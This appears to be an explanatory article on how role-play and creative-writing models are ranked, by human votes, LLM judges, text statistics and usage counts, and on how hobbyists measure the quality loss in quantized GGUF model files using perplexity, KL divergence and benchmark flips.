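GPT-4.1 went from last of the eleven models to first, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from third to last. RP-Bench describes the ranking as inverted, but the rank correlation between the two columns is only −0.13, on a scale where +1 means the same order and −1 means the exact reverse. With eleven models, a correlation has to be beyond about 0.6 in either direction to stand out from chance. The negative value also depends on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, since the correlation among the other nine models is +0.35. The safer reading is that the single-reply votes were almost no help in predicting which model would do well over twelve turns.

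The whole-dialogue votes did moderately agree with an LLM judge. Claude Sonnet 4 had marked every session out of five, and across the 20 models its average marks correlated with the whole-dialogue ratings at +0.495, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. The single-reply ratings had correlated slightly negatively with all the LLM-judge methods, between −0.31 and −0.07, and RP-Bench's first headline finding is that LLM judges disagree with humans. Much of this disagreement may have arisen because the judge had marked long sessions while the humans had seen only one reply.

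The second experiment is small, with about 43 votes per model. Its intervals are 340 to 430 points wide, and even those of first-placed Opus 4.7 and last-placed Gemini 2.5 Flash overlap. Besides having longer conversations, it used deliberately awkward scenarios, and people willing to read two 12-turn dialogues before voting may have different tastes from people who vote on single replies. According to the project, its methods were calibrated on about a dozen chats by about five role-players, and its results reflect the tastes of those who took part.

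Anyone who builds a role-play ranking on single replies now has to show that it predicts what people prefer in longer sessions, not just their first impressions. Surge AI makes a similar complaint about Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, saying that users often spend a few seconds on each pair and reward confident, polished prose. Surge has a commercial reason to say this, because it runs a competing leaderboard with professional writers as judges. But data from RP-Bench, a project without that commercial interest, suggest the same problem.

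### LLM judges

Many rankings use a model to judge the writing because few people will read thousands of pages of amateur fiction for free. The best known of these among hobbyists is the creative-writing test in EQ-Bench, a family of benchmarks by Samuel Paech. A Japanese guide to the test's third version, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), quotes its documentation at length and gives the cost of testing as about $10 per model.

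The model being tested writes 96 pieces, three for each of 32 prompts. The prompts ask for things that models do badly, such as humour, romance, keeping track of where people are standing, and narrators that are animals or objects. Paech chose difficult prompts because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart on the previous version. The judge, a Claude Sonnet model, first marks each piece against a rubric, and these marks determine the model's provisional rank. It then compares the model's pieces with those of similarly ranked models on nine criteria, giving the better piece one to five plus signs on each. Glicko, a variant of the Elo system, converts the results into ratings, with larger margins counting for more, and the comparisons continue until the model's rank settles. Two models have fixed ratings, DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the tiny ministral-3b at 200. This stretches the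 scale, so a 50-point lead doesn't mean a 57% chance of winning, as it would in standard Elo.

Paech tried to remove several known biases. The test cuts every piece off at 4,000 characters so that extra length doesn't raise a model's score, and two of the nine criteria penalize showy vocabulary and piled-up metaphors. According to the documentation, the judge may still score its own writing higher, and it marks erotic material down heavily. The documentation also says that this is not a test of role-play, because models tuned for role-play write casual, conversational prose and tend to score poorly. A hobbyist who picks a role-play model from the top of this table is therefore likely to miss the models trained for role-play.

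Surge AI tested the same judge against expert writers and reports that they agreed as little as 43% of the time, when chance would give 50%. "As little as" suggests that this was the worst of several results, but Surge doesn't give the others. In one example, models were asked for a short story about leaving high school for college. One model produced four metaphors in its first five sentences, and several human judges unanimously preferred the plainer story by Gemini 3 Flash. The LLM judge favoured Gemini on both criteria that penalize overwriting, with a total of three plus signs, but favoured the overwritten story on the other seven criteria, with a total of 28. Adding a penalty for purple prose doesn't help much if the judge also counts purple prose as originality, atmosphere and insight into character.

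A judge's choice between two texts can also depend on which one it reads first. RP-Bench ran 168 comparisons twice, swapping the order, and 64% of the verdicts flipped. A judge that chose at random would flip 50% of the time, so this one was responding more to the position of a reply than to its contents. Discarding the flipped verdicts would leave about 60 usable comparisons. *Judging the Judges*, a study of 15 LLM judges and more than 150,000 verdicts, found that position bias varies with the judge and the task, and depends strongly on how far apart the two answers are in quality. Two competent replies to the same scene are often close in quality, which may explain why RP-Bench's figure is so high. Newer judges do better but still show position bias. In a test of 27 models listed by Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*, the steadiest one changed 19.8% of its verdicts when the order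 changed.

Whether judges favour their own writing is harder to establish, because a good model may deserve the high marks it gives itself. An older EQ-Bench page, *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, measured self bias as the gap between the score a judge gave its own work and the predicted score, and family bias as the same gap for models from the same maker. The samples were small, according to the page. Yang, Qiu and Deng (2026) addressed the problem by constructing pairs of answers of nearly equal quality, so that any consistent preference had to come from the judge. Across 20 models, the more capable ones were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. Having the judge assess several aspects separately reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

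Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) think that researchers have overestimated self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong is a poor judge of other answers to it, and may choose a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. They argue that allowing for this could remove 89.6% of the measurement error. Their check requires knowing which answers are wrong, so nobody can apply it directly to fiction, and the size of the bias in writing tests remains unclear. RP-Bench offers some reassurance, because its Claude judge gave two Claude models the highest marks and human readers of whole dialogues also ranked those two first.

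Rankings also depend on how the judge is told to score. Besides giving marks out of five, the judge in RP-Bench started each session at 100 points and deducted some for every flaw, including 15 for a fatal one. Average scores from the two methods correlate at only 0.27. DeepSeek V4 Pro is joint third on the marks but second from last of 20 on the deductions. Its low rank on deductions is due to one of its eight sessions, which scored −177. Excluding that session would raise its average from 19.4 to about 47 and put it third. A case can be made for counting the session or for excluding it, but the choice has such a large effect because there are only eight sessions.

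A panel of judges should at least dilute any one model's quirks. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes a test in which models had to work ten assigned elements into a short story and a panel of LLMs marked the results from 0 to 10. It had covered 50 models by August 2025, when it replaced the marks with comparisons between pairs of stories. Panels don't help with biases that the judges share, though, and EshAlora found a possible example in 2026. When Claude models of different sizes read stories with dark scenes, the smaller ones judged them more harshly, and the smallest added a crisis line. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single reading and the models didn't all see the same version of the text. Such a bias would matter, however, because dark scenes are common in role-play and leaderboards often use smaller models as judges to save money.

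### Separating willingness from quality

The PlotPoints leaderboard, run by the role-play software maker RoleCall Studios, reports a model's writing craft separately from its willingness to write adult intimacy and graphic violence. A single score can't show whether the writing was bad or the subject was the problem, as when a judge marks down erotica or a model refuses to write a violent scene. The fourth round covers 71 models, 70 with craft scores and 58 with willingness results. Users who never write such scenes can ignore the willingness results. RoleCall also keeps human votes separate from machine verdicts because, it says, they measure different things.

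This avoids the double counting in the UGI Index, where a refusal lowers the score twice. RoleCall is also more open about its method than DontPlanToEnd, and publishes its prompts, judge's instructions, scoring rubric and software. But it withholds the full replies to the boundary tests, so outsiders can't check whether the replies it counted as willing really were. RoleCall's first two rounds may share data with RP-Bench, because they have the same numbers of models (11 for single replies and 20 for full sessions) and the page credits an original source. They therefore can't be counted as an independent check on RP-Bench.

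PlotPoints leaves out role-play fine-tunes that exist only as files on Hugging Face, which is a larger gap for people who run models at home. Every model on the leaderboard runs through OpenRouter, because home set-ups differ and a mismatched one can, in RoleCall's words, "quietly poison results". RoleCall wants to include local fine-tunes and is looking for a service that hosts many of them under the same conditions.

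### Statistics of the text

Some hobbyists have tried to avoid using judges, or to need them only once. The simplest early rankings were one person's opinion. *The LLM Creativity benchmark*, last updated in May 2024, used one person's hand-graded scores for answers to 24 questions, half of them safe and half likely to run into a model's restrictions. Reading every answer is slow, and DontPlanToEnd automated part of the work for the early UGI Leaderboard.

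Each model wrote one story from the same prompt. DontPlanToEnd rated each story from 0 to 1 for writing quality and for following the prompt, then calculated 13 statistics of its vocabulary and sentences. DontPlanToEnd used a regression, which finds the weighted combination of inputs that best predicts an outcome, to predict the ratings from these statistics. The regression's output went into the UGI score. DontPlanToEnd described the regression as recognizing the styles that "people like", but all the ratings came from one person. DontPlanToEnd also acknowledged that a single short story couldn't give a perfect ranking.

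The regression also did not account for plot or whether the text made sense. Shuffling the sentences of a good story would be obvious to a reader but would leave most word counts unchanged. Whether a higher value of a statistic is better is also a matter of taste. One of the 13 statistics was the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from the number of words with three or more syllables, and the leaderboard treated a higher value as better. EQ-Bench's table includes a similar measure, the share of words with three or more syllables, but its judge is instructed to penalize showing off with vocabulary.

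Some statistics mostly measure length. RP-Bench calculated the share of distinct words in 3,569 replies. Grok 4.1 averaged 137 words per reply and had one of the highest shares, 0.796, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 534 words and had the lowest, 0.551. Longer texts repeat words like "the" and "she" more often, so the share falls as replies get longer. RP-Bench warns readers to compare only models that write at similar length.

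A narrow statistic can still reveal a specific bad habit. *NC Bench*, made by the writing-software company Novelcrafter, scores models with fixed tests instead of AI judges. In late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led its overall table with 96.43%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Neon with 96.39%. One of its tests, *Sentence opener variety*, ranks models very differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old and cheap model, is first with 93%, and Llama 3.1 8B, which runs on almost any gaming computer, scores 83.5% to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 72.8%. This score alone is a poor basis for choosing a writing model, but someone tired of paragraphs in which every sentence starts with "She" can use it to find a model that varies its openings.

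Statistics can also detect *mode collapse*, a model's tendency to produce the same few ideas again and again, which a reader of one story cannot. *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern Branwen, argues that benchmarks miss it because they score each output in isolation. A model's first story can be excellent, but readers may tire of its stories by the fifth if the heroine always has the same name and scar. EQ-Bench partly measures this repetition, with one column for words and phrases that a model repeats across its pieces and another for phrases that language models in general overuse.

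### Usage counts

OpenRouter's *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage* ranks models by the total prompt and reply tokens each processed in the past seven days. In late 2026 the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was first, Tencent's Hy4 second and the earlier DeepSeek V4.1 Flash third. OpenRouter notes that the figures reflect adoption, not quality.

The count covers all of a model's traffic, not only role-play. OpenRouter itself recommends most of the top ten for coding or work as agents, and a model could climb the list without being used for role-play at all. Price also matters. The leading DeepSeek model costs $0.036 per million input tokens, while Claude Opus 5.5, also in the top ten, costs $4, so someone who role-plays for hours every evening has a good reason to choose DeepSeek even if Claude writes better.

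Role-play also inflates token counts, regardless of the number of players. The model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the user's software normally sends the whole story again with each new one. If every exchange adds 300 tokens, a hundred exchanges make a story of 30,000 tokens, but the prompts add up to about 1.5 million. A few devoted players can therefore account for more tokens than many people who try a model briefly. Such long sessions are some evidence in the model's favour, since people seldom play a hundred exchanges with a model they dislike, but a ranking by total tokens doesn't separate them from a programmer's long coding session.

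## Measuring what compression does to a model

After choosing a model, a user still has to choose a file. *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) tested 87 compressed copies of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, which seven uploaders had published by late April 2026. The smallest of Unsloth's copies was 9.6 gigabytes, compared with 54.7 for the uncompressed model. Lee and colleagues had found that volunteers often published such files without evaluating them. That gap has since narrowed, because several hobbyists and companies now compare dozens of copies of a popular model with the original.

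### Why two 4-bit copies differ

The number in a file's name describes only part of how the model is compressed. In Q4_0, one of the oldest formats, weights are grouped into blocks of 32. The software stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7 and multiplies it by the block's scale to recover an approximate value. With a scale of 0.01, a weight of 0.034 is stored as 3 and restored as 0.030. Each extra bit roughly halves the gap between neighbouring values, which cuts the average squared error to about a quarter, as Kurt (2026) explains in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, a study of 13 llama.cpp formats.

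Newer formats called K-quants, such as Q4_K_M, group weights into super-blocks of 256, divide these into smaller groups with their own scales, and compress the scales as well. They also use more bits for the parts of the network that are more sensitive to rounding. The last letter (S, M or L) indicates how many parts get the extra bits.

Uploaders can also vary how they compress a model. Many first run sample text through it to learn which weights affect its output most, and record the results in an importance matrix, or imatrix. The software uses this matrix to decide which weights to round more carefully. Uploaders who use different sample text, or keep different parts of the network at higher precision, produce different files with the same label.

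### Perplexity, KL divergence and top-1 agreement

The oldest of the common measures is perplexity. The tester gives the model a text, usually from Wikipedia, and records the probability p that the model assigned to each token before seeing it. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. In Kurt's test, uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B had a perplexity of 7.32, and a 3-bit copy had 8.96.

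Perplexity ignores the tokens that didn't come next, and this makes it a blunt way to compare a copy with its original. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the two models' full lists of probabilities at each position. If the original gives a token the probability p and the copy gives it q, then

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only three possible tokens.

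| Token | Original (p) | Copy (q) | p ln(p/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.107 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.043 |
| Third | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.035 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.029 |

The divergence is about 0.029 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Individual terms can be negative, but the total can't be, and it is zero only when the two lists are identical. Perplexity can improve even when the copy has drifted from the original. If the second token had come next in the text, the copy would have scored better because it gave that token a probability of 0.20, against the original's 0.15. Over a long text, these accidental gains offset some of the losses.

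KL divergence has a weakness too, because it rises sharply when the copy gives almost no probability to a token the original might choose. If the copy had given the third token 0.0001, that token alone would have contributed 0.31 to the total, although the original would choose it only one time in twenty. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, therefore prefer measures that cannot exceed 1. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. For the three tokens above it is 0.10, so 10% of the probability would have to move to turn one list into the other.

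Top-1 agreement, a simpler measure, is the share of positions at which the copy and the original have the same most likely token. They agree in the example, since both give the first token the highest probability. But if the original had given its top two tokens probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40 and the copy had reversed them, they would have disagreed, even though the divergence would have been only about 0.0002.

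*Qwen3.8-27B — FP8 block + AWQ*, the page for an 8-bit copy meant for servers, separates disagreements over near-ties, which seldom matter, from more serious ones. The page reports that the copy agreed with the original at 96.22% of 142,727 positions. The two disagreed at 22.83% of near-ties but at only 0.79% of the positions where the original was confident. The uploader made both the file and the measurement, but reporting the two rates separately is a good idea whoever does it.

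Top-1 agreement matters most to people who set the software to always choose the most likely token. Most people have it choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, so even two picks from the original model can differ. Migdał, in *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, calculated that two random picks from the uncompressed model would match only 48.5% of the time. The match rate between a compressed copy and the original stayed close to that figure until the copies got down to about three bits.

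### localbench

The most systematic comparisons between uploaders come from oobabooga's newsletter, localbench. Its post *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* describes the procedure in enough detail to follow.

The reference is an uncompressed GGUF file in BF16, a 16-bit format. The test material contains about 250,000 tokens in six categories: coding, general chat, tool calling, science, non-Latin scripts and long documents of up to about 30,000 tokens. Each sample is a complete conversation, which the software formats with the chat template from the model's official release, not the one stored in the GGUF file, so a faulty template in one uploader's file can't distort the comparison.

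The model then reads the conversation without writing anything. At each position, it returns the log-probabilities of its 40 most likely next tokens. The test program calculates the divergence over every token that appears in either model's top 40. If a token is missing from one list, the program assigns it the lowest log-probability on that list minus 2, which makes its probability about a seventh of the lowest on the list. The program averages the results over all positions and also reports top-1 agreement.

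localbench regards the probability outside the top 40 as negligible. A hobbyist who built a similar tool for Apple computers checked this kind of shortcut and found that keeping only the top 64 tokens lowered one 4-bit copy's mean divergence by about 7%. The order of the six copies in that test stayed the same, which is what a ranking needs. Having the model read instead of write is a bigger simplification. A model that writes a long answer has to continue from its own mistakes, while a model in this test gets the correct text back at every step.

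For localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark*, oobabooga tested 53 copies of a Google model: 27 from bartowski, 21 from Unsloth, three from lmstudio-community and two from ggml-org. A file counted as best for its size if no smaller file had a lower divergence. Eight of the nine files that Unsloth made with its "dynamic" method, which gives extra bits to sensitive parts of the network, qualified. So did some of Unsloth's other files and some of bartowski's, and neither uploader was ahead at every size. The lmstudio-community and ggml-org files qualified only at Q8_0, where all four uploaders' copies were identical, and localbench advises against those two uploaders' other files.

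Unsloth also made the BF16 reference, which looks like a conflict of interest. If its conversion contained an error, its own compressed copies might share it and appear unfairly close to the reference. The identical Q8_0 results make this unlikely, since copies from a different conversion would probably have differed at least slightly.

The results by category are harder to accept. Even the Q8_0 copies had a divergence of 0.466 on long documents and 0.222 on non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.069 on science and 0.078 on tool calling. localbench attributes its generally high figures to harder material, and says that the figures of 0.01 to 0.03 people have seen elsewhere for a 4-bit copy probably came from short Wikipedia passages. But 0.466 for an 8-bit copy is higher than Unsloth measured for any of the 29 copies of a Qwen model it compared, some of which used about two bits per weight. Gemma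 4 may be unusually sensitive to compression on long documents, or a software fault may account for some of the difference. Running the reference against itself would help check the software, since the result should be exactly zero, but localbench doesn't mention doing this in its description of its method. The ranking could still be right if a fault affected every copy alike.

Because localbench averages over tokens, one 30,000-token document counts as much as a hundred 300-token chats. For a reader who only chats in English, the figure for that category is more useful than the overall one.

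The Qwen 3.6 27B test covered 26 copies from bartowski, 23 from mradermacher, 21 from Unsloth, 11 from Jackrong, three from lmstudio-community, two from ubergarm and one from ggml-org. Anyone can see which files oobabooga tested and how, but only paying subscribers can see which ones were best for their size. The modified version of llama.cpp is also public. The method post doesn't link to the 250,000 tokens of test material or the complete test program, and a reader who wanted to use them had to ask. Nobody else can repeat the test exactly, which is also true of the UGI Leaderboard because its questions are private.

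### What an average hides

In April 2026, the hobbyist with the Apple tool measured six copies of Qwen 3.6 27B on Wikipedia text. The 8-bit copy had a mean divergence of 0.014 and a median of 0.0006, so its predictions were almost identical to the original's at half of the positions. The maximum was above 21. A divergence that large at a single position would require the original to assign nearly 100% probability to a token that the copy assigned less than a one-in-a-billion probability.

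The other published figures give a rough estimate of how much these bad positions contribute to the mean. The divergence was below 0.0045 at 95% of positions and below 0.030 at 99%. The best 99% of positions therefore contributed at most about 0.0055 to the mean of 0.014, so the worst 1% account for at least 60% of it. Two copies with the same mean could feel quite different if one is slightly off everywhere and the other is nearly perfect with an occasional large error. A single wrong token can matter more than thousands of tiny shifts to someone generating a long program.

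The maximum isn't a good way to rank copies either. It was between 21 and 27 for all six, from 8-bit to 4-bit, so the extreme values may reflect a few peculiar places in the text or a fault in the measurement. Unsloth reports the mean and the 99.9th percentile, which depends less on a single token than the maximum does.

The test text affects the result as much as the choice of statistic does. On about 50 short prompts, the same 8-bit copy had a mean divergence of 0.0016, roughly a ninth of its mean on longer passages. One 4-bit copy beat another by about 16% on the short prompts but by only 3% on the longer text. Divergences from different tests are therefore not comparable, even for the same file.

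The table also contained a misleadingly labelled file. Unsloth's "4-bit" copy for Apple computers averaged 8.6 bits per weight, because it stored many parts at higher precision, and took up 26.2 gigabytes. A plain 6-bit copy was smaller, at 22.8 gigabytes, and had half the mean divergence from the original model.

### Uploaders who measure their own files

Many measurements come from the people who made the files. Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) compares 29 copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 14 of them its own, and calls Unsloth's files state of the art at nearly all sizes. Its table has enough detail to check the claim. By mean divergence, 12 of Unsloth's 14 files are the best for their size, meaning no smaller file in the table is closer to the original. The same is true of three of bartowski's eight files and all four from an uploader called AesSedai. Unsloth covers far more sizes,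 but AesSedai's files are at least competitive at the sizes they cover. AesSedai's Q5_K_M, for instance, is two gigabytes smaller than Unsloth's Q6_K_S and closer to the original.

The table includes three files labelled Q4_K_M.

| Uploader | Size (GB) | Perplexity | Mean KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsloth | 18.49 | 6.6053 | 0.0192 |
| bartowski | 19.77 | 6.6097 | 0.0182 |
| AesSedai | 20.62 | 6.5665 | 0.0096 |

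AesSedai's file is about two gigabytes larger than Unsloth's and has half the divergence. Neither the label "Q4_K_M" nor the uploader's name is enough to identify the file a test used. The sizes in Unsloth's table match files that Unsloth replaced on March 5, 2026. One replacement is 20.7 gigabytes, up from 19.2, and has half the maximum divergence. A file downloaded today may differ from the one in the table, so a careful tester would also publish the checksum of the file they used.

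Uploaders can gain an advantage through their choice of sample text. Most comparisons use short Wikipedia passages, so a file whose importance matrix came from similar passages tends to do well on them. Unsloth, which uses long chats and tool calls instead, says this is why its files sometimes have higher perplexity than rivals' files. The explanation is convenient for Unsloth but plausible, and its files did well on localbench's conversations. That test may have favoured Unsloth, though, because its chats, tool calls and long documents resemble the sample text Unsloth says it uses.

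On the *Kimi-K2.6-GGUF* page, ubergarm claims the best perplexity for the memory used but gives no rival's figures for comparison. The six files range from 544 GiB, with a perplexity of 1.84, to 219 GiB, with a perplexity of 3.33 (a GiB is about 7% more than a gigabyte). Ubergarm describes the smallest as "only for the desperate". The page gives the recipe for each file and names the Wikipedia text used, so anyone with enough memory can repeat the measurement. Although ubergarm has an interest in the result, this test is easier to check than oobabooga's independent one.

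Commercial and social incentives also favour speed over care. According to The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, uploaders race to release the first copies of a new model because early copies get many downloads and are then promoted by the makers of popular programs. The Kaitchup is a newsletter by Benjamin Marie, who tests other people's files and sells subscriptions. He also publishes some quantized models, though those described in the newsletter are in formats for a different kind of software.

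### Does a small divergence mean equal performance?

A copy with zero divergence would behave exactly like the original. People choosing a file want to know how much divergence it can have before it gets worse at their tasks.

An uncompressed model's score varies from run to run when the software picks tokens at random, so a compressed copy whose score stays within that variation has no noticeable loss. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that within this range, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL divergence across seven models. A very small divergence is therefore good evidence that a copy will score like the original on ordinary benchmarks.

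Equal scores are weak evidence that a compressed copy behaves like the original model. The copy may lose some correct answers, gain others by luck, and finish with the same total. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) calls these changes flips, counts them in both directions, and finds that their number correlates well with KL divergence.

Qamar and colleagues compressed five smaller models in five ways and ran four benchmarks. With a Q4_0 copy of Teuken-7B, accuracy on questions about everyday physics went from 68.9% to 68.7%, but 4.84% of the answers flipped. The total variation distance was 0.56, so more than half of the probability had moved. That figure makes the change look larger than it was, because they measured the distance only at the point where the answer should begin, while the score depended on the probability of each complete answer. Compression can change how a model is likely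 to begin a reply without changing which answer it rates highest. Qamar and colleagues note that divergence doesn't establish whether a model is correct, safe or pleasant to use.

An uploader's test of Qwen3.8 27B gives a clearer view of flips. The original and four compressed copies answered the same 800 questions, and the original got 696 right. According to *Qwen3.8 27B STQ*, a Q4_K_M copy got 692 right, a smaller 4-bit copy called IQ4_XS got 685, and a 3-bit copy called IQ3_XXS got 688. Three bits appeared to be better than four. The page also gives the result of a McNemar test for each copy, which considers only the questions where exactly one of the two models was right. With the exact form of the test, the published p-values imply these flips:

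| Copy | Correct answers lost | Correct answers gained | Total flips | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4_K_M | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0.388 |
| IQ4_XS | 13 | 2 | 15 | 0.007 |
| IQ3_XXS | 20 | 12 | 32 | 0.215 |

The 3-bit copy had worse perplexity than IQ4_XS and changed twice as many answers, but more of its changes happened to be improvements. The uploader sensibly attributes the order of the two scores to chance in these 800 questions.

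Kurt's study of Llama 3.1 8B used five standard benchmarks, including grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and general knowledge (MMLU). Kurt made all the compressed copies from the same 16-bit file with llama.cpp's tool, so differences between uploaders did not affect the results. These are eight of the 14 results.

| Format | Reduction in size | Perplexity | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of five benchmarks |
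| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F16 (original) | none | 7.32 | 77.63 | 63.50 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 47% | 7.33 | 77.48 | 63.43 | 69.41 |
| Q5_0 | 65% | 7.43 | 79.08 | 63.18 | 69.92 |
| Q5_K_S | 65% | 7.43 | 75.66 | 63.36 | 69.02 |
| Q4_K_M | 69% | 7.56 | 77.41 | 62.43 | 69.15 |
| Q4_0 | 71% | 7.74 | 75.66 | 62.20 | 67.98 |
| Q3_K_M | 75% | 7.96 | 73.16 | 62.01 | 68.07 |
| Q3_K_S | 77% | 8.96 | 68.31 | 59.31 | 65.49 |

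Losses are small down to Q4_K_M, where MMLU falls by about one point. At Q3_K_S it falls by four, and performance is clearly worse, especially in mathematics, where each step depends on the previous one.

Kurt points out that Q5_0 and Q5_K_S have the same perplexity but differ by 3.4 points on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, and concludes that perplexity alone is not enough to choose a format. The conclusion is reasonable, but the example is weak. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and a gap that size between two scores picked out of a large table could easily be mostly luck. Kurt warns against reading much into Q5_0's lead over the original, but then ranks the formats by average score and size, which makes Q5_0 appear better than Q8_0 and Q6_K because it is smaller and scored higher. All three are probably about as good as the original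 on these benchmarks, in which case Q5_0's advantage is its size.

Marie uses harder questions, since a damaged model can still do well on easy ones. In *Summary of Qwen3.5 GGUF Evaluations + My Evaluation Method* (2026), Marie tested each compressed copy on between 750 and 998 questions about programming, advanced science, general knowledge and mathematics. Marie reports the relative increase in errors. If the original gets 10 of 100 questions wrong and the copy gets 15 wrong, errors have risen by 50%, although accuracy has fallen by only five points. This measure makes damage to a strong model easier to see, but it can also make a difference of a few answers look large.

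Marie treats changes of up to about 10% in the number of errors as noise. Suppose the original model got 150 of 750 questions wrong, and 75 answers flipped at random. The number of errors would typically change by up to 17 in either direction, or 11%, so the rule is about right for a model with that many errors. The same number of flips would cause a larger percentage change for a model that made fewer errors.

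The largest Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion weights, held up well under compression. One copy stored most of its weights as −1, 0 or +1, which cut the memory from about 800 gigabytes to 94, and its errors rose by 18.4%. A 2-bit copy of 137 gigabytes scored within the margin of error of the original. The smaller Qwen3.5 models tolerated less compression, and for them Marie recommends four bits, accepts three in some cases and advises against two. Even at two bits, the damage hardly showed on easy mathematics questions, but it did show on general knowledge and difficult reasoning. A hobbyist who tries a 2-bit copy on a few familiar puzzles could therefore miss it.

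Changes other than compression can also make a downloaded file worse. Marie tested 6-bit copies of the two most popular uncensored versions of Qwen3.5 9B, and both did considerably worse than a 4-bit copy of the ordinary model. Removing the refusals had apparently reduced their accuracy more than compressing the weights had.

MiniMax M2.5, a large model from a Chinese company, gave the opposite result from the big Qwen. The Kaitchup found that even 4-bit copies could score far below the original, though the uploaders had used broadly the same methods. Marie concludes that no single rule, such as always choosing Q4_K_M, is safe for every model, and says Llama 3.1 8B also degrades noticeably at four bits. Kurt's 4-bit K-quants of the instruction-tuned version lost only about a third of a point on average, so the measured loss may depend on how hard the questions are.

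The MiniMax test also produced the best-known case in which the file with the lower KL divergence performed worse. By AesSedai's own measurements, its 3-bit copy had lower divergence and perplexity than Unsloth's 2-bit copy. But in Marie's test, Unsloth's copy did better on programming and general knowledge, despite being 11 gigabytes smaller. Unsloth, which has an obvious interest in the result, cites it as proof that the two statistics can mislead. It also seems to have swapped the labels for the two statistics, since it reports perplexities of 0.3552 and 0.2441, and perplexity can't be below 1. If these are actually the divergences, both copies differed greatly from the original. The proportional relationship between divergence and accuracy holds for nearly lossless copies, but there is no reason to expect divergence to rank two badly damaged ones correctly.

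Migdał's July 2026 test of Qwen3.6 27B suggests roughly where compression starts to do damage. About 20 copies of the model attempted 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students. The uncompressed model solved 70.8%, and every copy with at least four bits scored about the same. Copies with a KL divergence below 0.05 performed close to the original, and all those above 0.08 did worse. Of the two plain 3-bit copies, Q3_K_M solved 73.3%, while Q3_K_S, which is 1.2 gigabytes smaller, solved only 54.2%, or 23 fewer problems. Kurt had found the same weakness in Q3_K_S with a different model and different questions, so it is probably real.

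Migdał's limits of 0.05 and 0.08 apply to one model, one text for measuring divergence and one kind of task, so they aren't a reliable guide to other tests. localbench's figures for 8-bit copies of Gemma exceed them in two categories, and in the Apple test of the same Qwen model, a plain 4-bit copy had a mean divergence of 0.113.

Migdał also tried less formal tests. Each copy drew a pelican on a bicycle, a test Willison made popular, and the differences looked random. Migdał then collected five pelicans per copy and had a Gemini model judge them in pairs. The judge couldn't reliably tell apart copies with four or more bits, but the smallest 2-bit copy lost about 19 of every 20 comparisons with an average copy. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, the results were mostly noise because many runs hit the 15-minute limit.

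These tests took 37 hours on a laptop and $1,430 of rented computing time. Marie's first tests took 10 to 20 hours per copy at $2.59 an hour, or roughly $26 to $52 each. In a divergence test, the model only has to read a fixed text once, so hobbyists can rank 87 files by divergence but seldom run a hard exam on even a tenth of them.

### When the software is at fault

An early result looks much worse than most of these. In November 2024, Paul Gauthier tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on the code-editing benchmark for Aider, his programming assistant. *Quantization matters* (Willison, 2024) reports that the original weights scored 71.4%, while Ollama's Q4_K_M version scored 53.4%. Many readers would attribute that gap to four-bit compression.

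Another possible explanation is Ollama's default context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. According to Ollama's *FAQ*, the default was 2,048 tokens. A coding assistant sends instructions, whole files and earlier messages, so it can exceed that within a few exchanges. In Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026), a tester using Aider describes how Ollama then discards the oldest text without warning, and the model begins to repeat itself, contradict itself or delete code it has just written. The tester could easily have mistaken this for a lack of ability in the model.

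A short context window doesn't explain Gauthier's gap by itself, though. Ollama's uncompressed copy scored 71.4%, the same as the original weights, and if both Ollama runs had used the default window, both should have lost text. The window could account for the difference only if the two runs had different settings, or if the compressed copy wrote longer replies and ran out of room more often. The two scores alone aren't enough to tell whether either happened. They show how two particular set-ups performed in 2024, and are a poor guide to how much four-bit compression lowers performance now, since several later tests of Qwen models have found little or no loss.

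Uncompressed models can fall short of their published scores too. *Benchmarking Quantized LLMs for Local Coding Agents Part 3* (2026) tested copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes faults in real software projects. The best result was 46.0%, compared with the 69.2% that Qwen reports. The author found that some numbers in the file were stored at higher precision than in the original release, so rounding could not explain the whole gap. The agent program may explain part of it. Qwen reported only 51.6% for a different coding model run with OpenHands, the agent program used in the home test.

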